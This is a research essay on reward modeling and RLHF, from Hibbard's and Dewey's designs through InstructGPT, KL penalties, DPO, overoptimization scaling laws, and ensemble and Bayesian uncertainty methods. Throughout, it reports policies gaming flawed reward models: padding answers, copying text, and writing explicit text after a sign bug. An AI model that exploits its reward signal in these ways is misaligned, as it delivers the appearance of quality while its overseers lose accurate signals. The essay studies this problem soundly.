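Hibbard's 2012 design resembles reward modeling more closely than anything in Dewey's paper does. In both, a learned system predicts how people would rate something, and a second system works to make the predicted rating high. Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which hard-wired a recognizer of happiness, is even closer to training with a frozen reward model. The Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models failed, on a much smaller scale, in the way Yudkowsky had predicted the 2001 proposal would.

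The likeness ends at how the two designs represent people. Hibbard's system has a separate model of every person and combines their ratings by a stated rule. A reward model of the 2017 kind has one score for each clip, which it learns from everybody's comparisons together. Suppose ten people must choose between two plans for a park:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by each of six people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
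| Rating by each of the other four | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average rating | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Share who prefer it in a comparison | 60% | 40% |

Hibbard's system would choose plan B, and the extra weight it gives the worst-off would widen B's lead. A reward model trained on these ten people's comparisons would score plan A higher by about 0.4, because a comparison records which plan someone prefers but not how much they would mind the other.

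Hibbard's modeled people judge a visualization of an entire future, computed from a model of the world, while the real raters in reward modeling judge clips one or two seconds long. A view of the whole scene would have exposed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. But Hibbard's approach requires an accurate model of the world and everyone in it, while training a reward model takes only a few thousand answers from raters.

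Both designs give the system that acts a single estimate of the goal rather than a distribution over goals like Dewey's. This similarity doesn't suggest that one group copied the other, since a single estimate is easier to compute.

No citation connects the two designs. Amodei and colleagues cite one paper by Hibbard, but it is about model-based utility, not modeled raters. Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2018 program cites him. Christiano and colleagues name Akrour's work, which is a much closer model for their design, so they more likely developed it independently of Hibbard.

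### Whether preference learning would have arrived anyway

Research on learning from human judgments was well under way before anyone connected it with the AGI papers. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a method for training a program through live human feedback. Akrour and colleagues published their first paper on learning policies from preferences in 2011, the same year Dewey proposed his value learner. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues formalized reinforcement learning from preferences in 2012, and the first survey of the subject had appeared by 2013.

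Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as scaling this kind of feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. That became possible only after other researchers had shown, from 2013 on, that neural networks could learn Atari games from the screen. By the time of their paper, several groups had also applied related methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning and imitation, to large networks. Since the method and the networks were both available, somebody would probably have combined them within a few years even without the AGI-11 conference.

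Concern about advanced AI probably affected who did this work first and how soon. The 2016 survey had proposed training a model to predict a costly human evaluation and using it wherever the real evaluation was missing. Within a year, two of its authors tried a version of this with other coauthors, and their 2017 paper expressed the hope of putting powerful systems in the service of "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in much the same words that simple goals cannot capture what people value. The phrase places the 2017 paper in a discussion that few earlier papers on preference learning were part of, but it doesn't prove that Christiano's group got the idea from Yudkowsky and Soares.

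The AGI papers more clearly influenced the analysis of what could go wrong. DeepMind's distinction between exploiting a faulty reward model and tampering with the reward process is based on work by Everitt and Hutter, who built on papers by Ring and Orseau, by Dewey, and by Hibbard. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and Ring and Orseau's delusion box gave researchers a reason to study tampering before any trained system could do much of it.

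The evidence of influence is weakest for the idea that was most Dewey's own, an agent that acts under uncertainty about its goal and plans to reduce that uncertainty. CIRL took its distribution over rewards from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, not from Dewey. The expected value of information, which gives such an agent a reason to reduce its uncertainty, also had more than one source. Christiano and colleagues wanted to choose their questions by it and cited two papers. One was by Akrour's group, and the other, which Leike co-wrote in 2016, was about agents that incur a penalty when they observe their reward.

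## What language model fine-tuning keeps of uncertainty about preferences

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system averaged three reward models, collected human judgments of the clips on which those models disagreed most, and kept collecting judgments as the agent's behavior changed. OpenAI then applied the method to language models. Over three papers, it dropped the averaging and the selection by disagreement, and cut back on collecting new judgments as the model changed.

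### From three reward models to one

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four texts, and a single reward model learned to predict their choices.

For the summaries, the system kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest output and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time to those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's output, with 60,000 human answers in each case. On the style tasks, fresh comparisons made no difference.

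Ziegler and colleagues still recommended collecting comparisons in large batches between training runs rather than continuously. With continuous collection, a bug in any one part of the system broke the whole training run, and by the time they identified a careless labeler, the reward model had often already learned from that person's answers. They also failed to notice that labelers were probably checking mainly for copied text, which is quick to do. The policy trained on those judgments copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. They added that batches would suit existing techniques for choosing informative questions.

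Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted the batches but not those techniques. They chose which summaries to compare by what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. They trained between 3 and 10 versions of each reward model, because the random starting values and the order of the data affected the result. They could have used these versions as an ensemble, but kept only the one that best predicted a held-out set of comparisons.

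The researchers also usually collected only one labeler's judgment per comparison so that the labelers could cover more comparisons. When three labelers judged the same comparison, taking their majority view raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The next paper produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

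1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the imitating model to score well on the reward model.

Labelers preferred the answers of a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger one could be unstable. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers could repeat the last two steps indefinitely, but most of the answers they had labelers compare came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

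| Paper | Reward models that guide the policy | How the questions are chosen | Comparisons of the policy's new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Three, averaged | By disagreement between the models | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | One | Without regard to uncertainty | Throughout training for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | One, the best of 3 to 10 | No systematic plan | In batches between training runs |
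| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | One | Rankings of sampled answers, mostly to customers' prompts | A minority of the data |

These papers give practical reasons, such as cost, data quality and ease of debugging. None of the papers argues that uncertainty about preferences doesn't matter.

InstructGPT's reward model also couldn't separate uncertainty from disagreement among labelers. The labelers agreed about 73% of the time, but usually only one judged a given comparison, so the data rarely showed which comparisons they disagreed on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that training a model on the average labeler's preference may be wrong when people disagree, for example when a text mostly affects a minority group.

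### The penalty for leaving the starting model

All three language-model papers added something that the 2017 system didn't have, a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. In Ziegler and colleagues' notation, the policy π maximizes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is the reward model's score. ρ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model would give that answer, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy now gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

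Suppose someone asks a chatbot how often to water tomatoes, and it can give either a plain answer or one padded out to twelve paragraphs. The starting model gives the plain answer 99% of the time. The reward model scores the plain answer 1 and, by mistake, the padded one 3. With β = 1, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Chance of the padded answer | Average score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
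| 1% (the starting model) | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 7% | 1.14 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 3 | 4.61 | −1.61 |

The second policy is the best possible one. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the padded answer every time. In general, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a score advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of an answer by *e* to the power 2/β. For β = 1 that is about 7.4, which raises the padded answer from 1% to 7%. With β = 0.5 it would reach 36%, and with β = 0.1 the chatbot would give it practically every time.

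The penalty limits damage because the reward model is usually least reliable on answers the starting model rarely gives. If the comparisons come mostly from the starting model, few will involve such answers. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one of the penalty's two purposes. The other was to keep the policy from always producing the same kind of text.

But the penalty depends only on how often the starting model gave an answer, not on how much evidence there is that people like it. If a thousand raters had confirmed that the rare answer was better, the fine-tuned model would still give it only 7% of the time. If the starting model had given both answers equally often, the mistaken one would rise to 88%, even if nobody had judged an answer like it.

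An accident during Ziegler and colleagues' project showed that the penalty has little to do with preferences. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

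### Bayes' rule applied to answers

The formula for the optimal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by the weight of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that this is the right way to understand the method. The starting model is the prior over texts, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. In the tomato example, the padded answer has a prior probability of 1%, the evidence multiplies its odds by 7.4, and its posterior probability is 7%.

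Korbak and colleagues argued that plain reward maximization would make a language model produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. A language model should usually be able to produce many different good texts, and the penalty preserves that variety. Other training methods that aim at a target distribution without maximizing a reward also work well. Korbak and colleagues concluded that the method succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Researchers still use the equivalence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take many steps.

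Dewey's probability distribution was over utility functions, whereas the one in Korbak and colleagues' account of fine-tuning is over texts, with the reward function treated as fixed evidence. The chatbot in the example gives the plain answer 93% of the time even though its reward model scores the other answer higher, so 93% is not the probability that people prefer the plain answer.

The penalty strength β determines how much weight the evidence gets. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces only a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth. However, developers choose β, and the formula does not require them to set it higher where the reward model has seen less data.

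Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given, but acknowledged that it is only a stand-in for what people want, that a policy can exploit its errors, and that disagreement among labelers makes the idea of one true reward function doubtful.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method solves the optimal-policy formula for the reward:

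$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so *Z* cancels out. The probability that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is then

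$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}},\qquad D=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}$$

Training adjusts the policy directly until these probabilities fit the recorded human choices. It uses no reinforcement learning, and including the starting model in the formula replaces the explicit penalty.

The tomato example shows that anyone with both models can still recover the implied reward from their probabilities. The padded answer's probability rose from 1% to 7%, a log ratio of about 1.94, and the plain answer's fell from 99% to 93%, a log ratio of about −0.06. The difference between the log ratios is 2, exactly the gap between the two scores.

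The method is simpler and takes less computation, and in its inventors' experiments it did at least about as well as the older one. It doesn't change how uncertainty is handled. It still fits one number to each answer, and in its basic form it uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it never collects judgments of the policy's own new answers.

### When a single score would be enough

Dropping the distribution over reward functions can be justified in theory. A risk-neutral policy that trains on a frozen reward model can't ask labelers anything, so, like Dewey's courier without its phone, it would do just as well acting on the average of the possible reward functions.

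The excuse applies only if the reward model really is that average. A reward model that training fits to comparisons is a point estimate, and many other functions may explain the data equally well. Suppose that in every comparison the longer answer also had more substance. The labelers' choices then fit the theory that people want substance and the theory that they want length:

| Answer | Substance | Length | Score if people want substance | Score if people want length | Average |
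|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, good | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Familiar, weak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Padded, unlike any in the data | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If the two theories are equally likely, an agent that averages their scores gives the good answer. A fitted reward model may match either theory or a mixture of them, depending partly on its random starting values. If it matches the theory that rewards length, the padded answer scores 6 and the policy learns to give it. Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of ten reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, but that wouldn't reveal the error here, because both theories predict all the familiar comparisons equally well.

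The two kinds of reward model differ most on unfamiliar answers, and optimization seeks out exactly those on which the reward model's score is too high. (The average isn't always safe either. A padded answer of length 10 would average 5 and beat the good one.)

One part of the mathematical model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) scores each answer by the mean of its possible true values, given the comparisons. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected score. As the policy is allowed to move further from the starting model, the expected true reward of the best-scoring policy can level off but can't fall, whereas in real training it often falls.

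### Measuring overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the policies' summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect systematically. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured true quality with the gold model.

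They tried two ways of optimizing. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, has the starting model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

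The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero at *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

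Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but didn't overoptimize noticeably more.

Gao and colleagues attributed the curves to two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better than average. Noise makes progress slower than the proxy's scores suggest, but it can't make quality fall. They attributed the fall in true quality mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs when the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. One of their examples is a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length far beyond the range where this was true.

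Although the penalty is widely used, it did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it had the same effect as stopping the training early. It raised the proxy's score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

They also estimated the value of the fresh comparisons that the language-model papers had cut back. If developers divide the same total distance into *k* rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional gain of β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen. They assumed, without testing it, that the coefficients stay the same from round to round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization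 but brings smaller gains each time.

The inventors of direct preference optimization left open whether their method had the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold model, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

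Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

They tested the part about *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or more when random noise had reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxies, plain log *M* fitted about as well.

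In either version, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. If quality followed the square-root rule exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Ten times as many would justify raising the KL limit by about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human judgments or with reinforcement learning.

### What supplies the training signal now

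Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes rewards from programs that check answers to math problems or run code against tests. The company avoided learned reward models for this part of the training because the model being trained could exploit them, but used them for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 adds written rubrics, which the model uses to compare its own answers on tasks no program can check. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles.

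| Source | What produces the reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A reward model that predicts people's choices | Answers unlike those people compared |
| AI grader | A language model's verdict | The grader's own mistakes and biases |
| Rubric or constitution | A grader that applies written criteria | Whatever the authors left out or the grader misreads |
| Checkable answer | A program that compares or runs the answer | Everything about the answer except what the program tests |

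A program that checks arithmetic can compute the correct sum, so it doesn't need to represent uncertainty about it. But correct arithmetic is only part of what a user wants, and other sources of reward still have to estimate the rest.

AI graders are subject to overoptimization too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing, where no program can check the result. They trained a large evaluator on Reddit users' votes for stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used the evaluator's labels on pairs of stories to train smaller AI judges, which compared the stories a policy wrote during training. People's preferences therefore reached the policy only through the evaluator and the judges, and nobody voted on the policy's own stories.

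Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the evaluator gave the higher peak rating to the policy trained with a verdict-only judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused these differences.

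One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy whose judge had received no special training was rated higher, at 542. A judge's accuracy on familiar material is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy, as the example of length and substance would also suggest.

The decline can begin almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so the policy had hardly moved by the measure the penalty uses. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger test fell by 43 percentage points, while the answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

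Raychev and colleagues' system made some use of a judge's inconsistency. The judge saw each pair of stories twice, in both orders, and the system discarded the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other. This keeps some unreliable verdicts out of the training data, but it doesn't detect a judge that is consistently wrong, and it gives the policy no reason to avoid the kind of story that confused the judge. Asking a reasoning judge the same question 5 or 16 times and taking the majority verdict made it slightly more accurate, but they used a single verdict for each order during training to save compute.

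## Attempts to give reward models a measure of their own uncertainty

A reward model's score doesn't show whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. Researchers have tried to add a measure of uncertainty to keep a policy away from answers with doubtful scores, to find the comparisons that would most improve the reward model, and to record where people want different things. More data would reduce doubt about a score but wouldn't remove disagreement between people.

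### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and scored each answer by the average minus a penalty for the spread:

$$R(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here *r* with the subscript *i* is the score from model *i*, the barred *r* is the average of all *k* scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They also tried a stricter rule that uses only the lowest of the five scores. Suppose the five models score a plain and a padded answer to the question about watering tomatoes, and λ is 0.5:

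| Answer | Five scores | Average | Variance | Average minus penalty | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Padded | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1 |

A policy that maximizes the average has no reason to prefer either answer, while both cautious rules favor the plain one.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in Gao and colleagues' setting, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of its labels, because human labelers disagree at about that rate. They first had the system choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised true quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

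In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it completely. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

### Errors that every model shares

The five models in that experiment all started from one pretrained language model. They differed only in the order of their training data and in the random starting values of the last layer, which produces the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much this common origin matters in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

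The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. The largest ones predicted about 71% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged five models and used the result to choose among summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

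| Reward used to choose summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

Penalizing disagreement usually added little to these gains, and the plain average generally performed best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for caution, but they trained on artificial labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones.

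Models with the same base share errors because fine-tuning starts from the same internal features. If the base model represents long answers and thorough answers in similar ways, each copy can learn to reward length, and each will extend that mistake to unfamiliar answers. Suppose that every model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and that any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of five then has a typical error of

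$$\sqrt{0.8+\frac{0.2}{5}}\approx 0.92$$

With independent errors, it would be 0.45. Because the errors are correlated, the five scores would differ from one another with a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so using their disagreement to estimate the error would give about half the real figure. Adding more models could never bring the error below 0.89.

Separate pretraining runs helped, but they didn't remove the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbot learned to answer with lists about half the time, although only 8% of the answers in the human data had that format. Their summarizer doubled the length of its summaries. Another summarizer, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case all five reward models rewarded the change, so penalizing disagreement among them would have had little effect. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well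 for borderline cases in familiar data, but they tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization takes the policy.

Ensembles that use less memory share even more of the model among their members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers on one language model, which take up about 9 gigabytes instead of the 90 that ten full models would need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on a common base did about as well as three separate reward models. This doesn't show that the common base is harmless, because full models fine-tuned from one base also have many errors in common.

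### Bayesian reward models

Ordinary training finds one set of weights for a reward model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that a Bayesian reward model instead has a probability distribution over the weights. It can therefore estimate how much its score for an answer might change with more data.

A simple version keeps the language model fixed and is uncertain only about the last layer. The language model turns a prompt and answer into a list of features, *z*, and the last layer adds them up with weights θ. In the form that *RewardUQ* (2026) tested, the score and its uncertainty are

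$$r=\theta^{\top}z,\qquad u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum(z^{+}-z^{-})(z^{+}-z^{-})^{\top}$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, with *z*⁺ for the answer people chose and *z*⁻ for the other. The identity matrix *I*, multiplied by λ, represents the prior. Each comparison increases *H* in the direction in which the two answers differed, which lowers the uncertainty for answers that vary in the same direction.

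This method can detect the confusion between length and substance. Suppose there are 100 comparisons between a good answer, with 4 units of substance and 4 of length, and a weak one with 2 of each. Let λ be 1 and let both features have a weight of 0.5:

| Answer | Substance | Length | Score | Uncertainty *u* | Score minus 0.5*u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, good | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
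| Heavily padded | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 1.5 |

Length and substance always went together in the comparisons, so *u* is large for an answer that has one without the other. The padded answer scores higher but loses once the uncertainty counts against it. This works only if the language model represents length and substance as different features. If it merges them, no distribution over the last layer's weights can separate them.

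*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian last layer with an ensemble of small scoring networks, an ensemble that also adjusts the language model's inner layers, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. It used three datasets of comparisons and base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but worse than the ensemble of small scoring networks on one dataset. The choice and size of the base model mattered most, and methods that kept the base model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The larger reward models tended to be overconfident. *RewardUQ* didn't test the methods in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which would produce the best policy.

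In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from a few non-negative hidden factors, aiming to separate the influence of length and style from the rest. They report substantially less overoptimization than with strong alternatives.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the weakness of ensembles far from the training data. Its system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest score after subtracting a penalty, which should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. The penalty might rule out a strange answer even if all five of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gave it a high score. But it could also rule out an unusual answer that people would have liked, a drawback it shares with the KL penalty.

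### Choosing which answers people compare

Christiano and colleagues had asked about the clips on which three reward models disagreed, with mixed results in games and robotics. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the idea on language models. They gave their system the answers to 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. To choose each one, the system drew 16 pairs at random and kept the pair that looked most informative.

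They tried three ways of choosing pairs. One picked the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, another picked the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, and the third picked the pair that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble rated highest. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

The 50% rule probably failed because it favors pairs on which people are evenly split, and another answer about such a pair reveals little. The ensemble should have avoided this problem, but its disagreement predicted its errors poorly. The correlation never exceeded 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues later supported this. Gleave and Irving also noted that a fixed pool might understate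 the benefit of choosing pairs, because a system that could write new ones might find more informative ones.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The system used ten small scoring networks on top of Gemini Nano, Google's small language model. Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the system chose two for comparison. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for the human rater.

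The best rule, double Thompson sampling, draws one of the ten networks at random and picks the answer that network scores highest. It then keeps drawing networks until one scores a different answer highest, and the rater compares the two answers. This rule matched the quality reached with 30,000 comparisons of randomly chosen answers, using only about a tenth as many comparisons. The best rule without uncertainty estimates did much worse.

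So did "infomax", which asks about the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. It learned quickly at first and then fell far behind. An example with two networks shows the likely reason:

| Answer | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 0 |

One network gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and the other gives it 27%. For C against D, the two estimates are 95% and 5%. Infomax selects C and D for the next question because the networks disagree more about that pair, though neither network would ever recommend C or D. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, where the reply could change which answer the system gives. The courier phones for a similar reason, although double Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the expected value of the reply.

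Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went further and retrained the policy as the comparisons came in. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 100 pairs of small networks to estimate uncertainty, and again a simulated rater. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000. They projected that with a million comparisons it would match ordinary fine-tuning on a billion, but this projection extends fitted curves far beyond the data.

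The tenfold saving also has more than one cause. Continuous retraining helped by itself, as did a small constant that the researchers added to every training signal to keep performance from collapsing. They chose questions using the infomax rule, which had done badly in 2024. It may have worked better here because the policy kept improving, so fewer questions were wasted on bad answers among the 16 it wrote for each prompt.

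Other recent results are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its selection method consistently beat the alternatives at predicting the human choices in a dataset from Anthropic. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection during direct preference optimization with modern language models and found that random selection was hard to beat. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested selection on simulated control tasks. Choosing the questions often helped when a program answered them, but no selection method did better than random when the labels came from a crowd of real people.

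The largest savings come from experiments with simulated raters. A simulated rater makes noisy choices, but one underlying score determines the probability of each choice, so there is a single correct reward function to find, whereas a crowd of people may not have one.

### When people want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on information missing from the model's input. This "hidden context" may be the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average chance of winning a comparison. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule.

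Suppose a chatbot can give four possible answers. Half of its users rate the joking answer at 5 and the other half rate it at −5. Everyone rates the bland answer at 0, the weak answer at −2 and the strong answer at 2.

| Opponent | Joking answer wins | Bland answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 50% | 100% |
| Strong answer | 50% | 0% |
| Each other | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A standard reward model gives the joking answer and the bland answer the same score, even though people disagree about the joking one and are all indifferent to the bland one. The comparisons differ, though, because the joking answer wins half the time against every other answer, while the bland one always beats the weak answer and always loses to the strong one.

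Distributional preference learning uses this pattern. Its reward model gives each answer a range of possible values, either as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ or as a list of values with a probability for each. With bell curves, the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A large σ pulls all of an answer's predicted results toward 50%, so training assigns one to the joking answer. This spread measures variation between contexts, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

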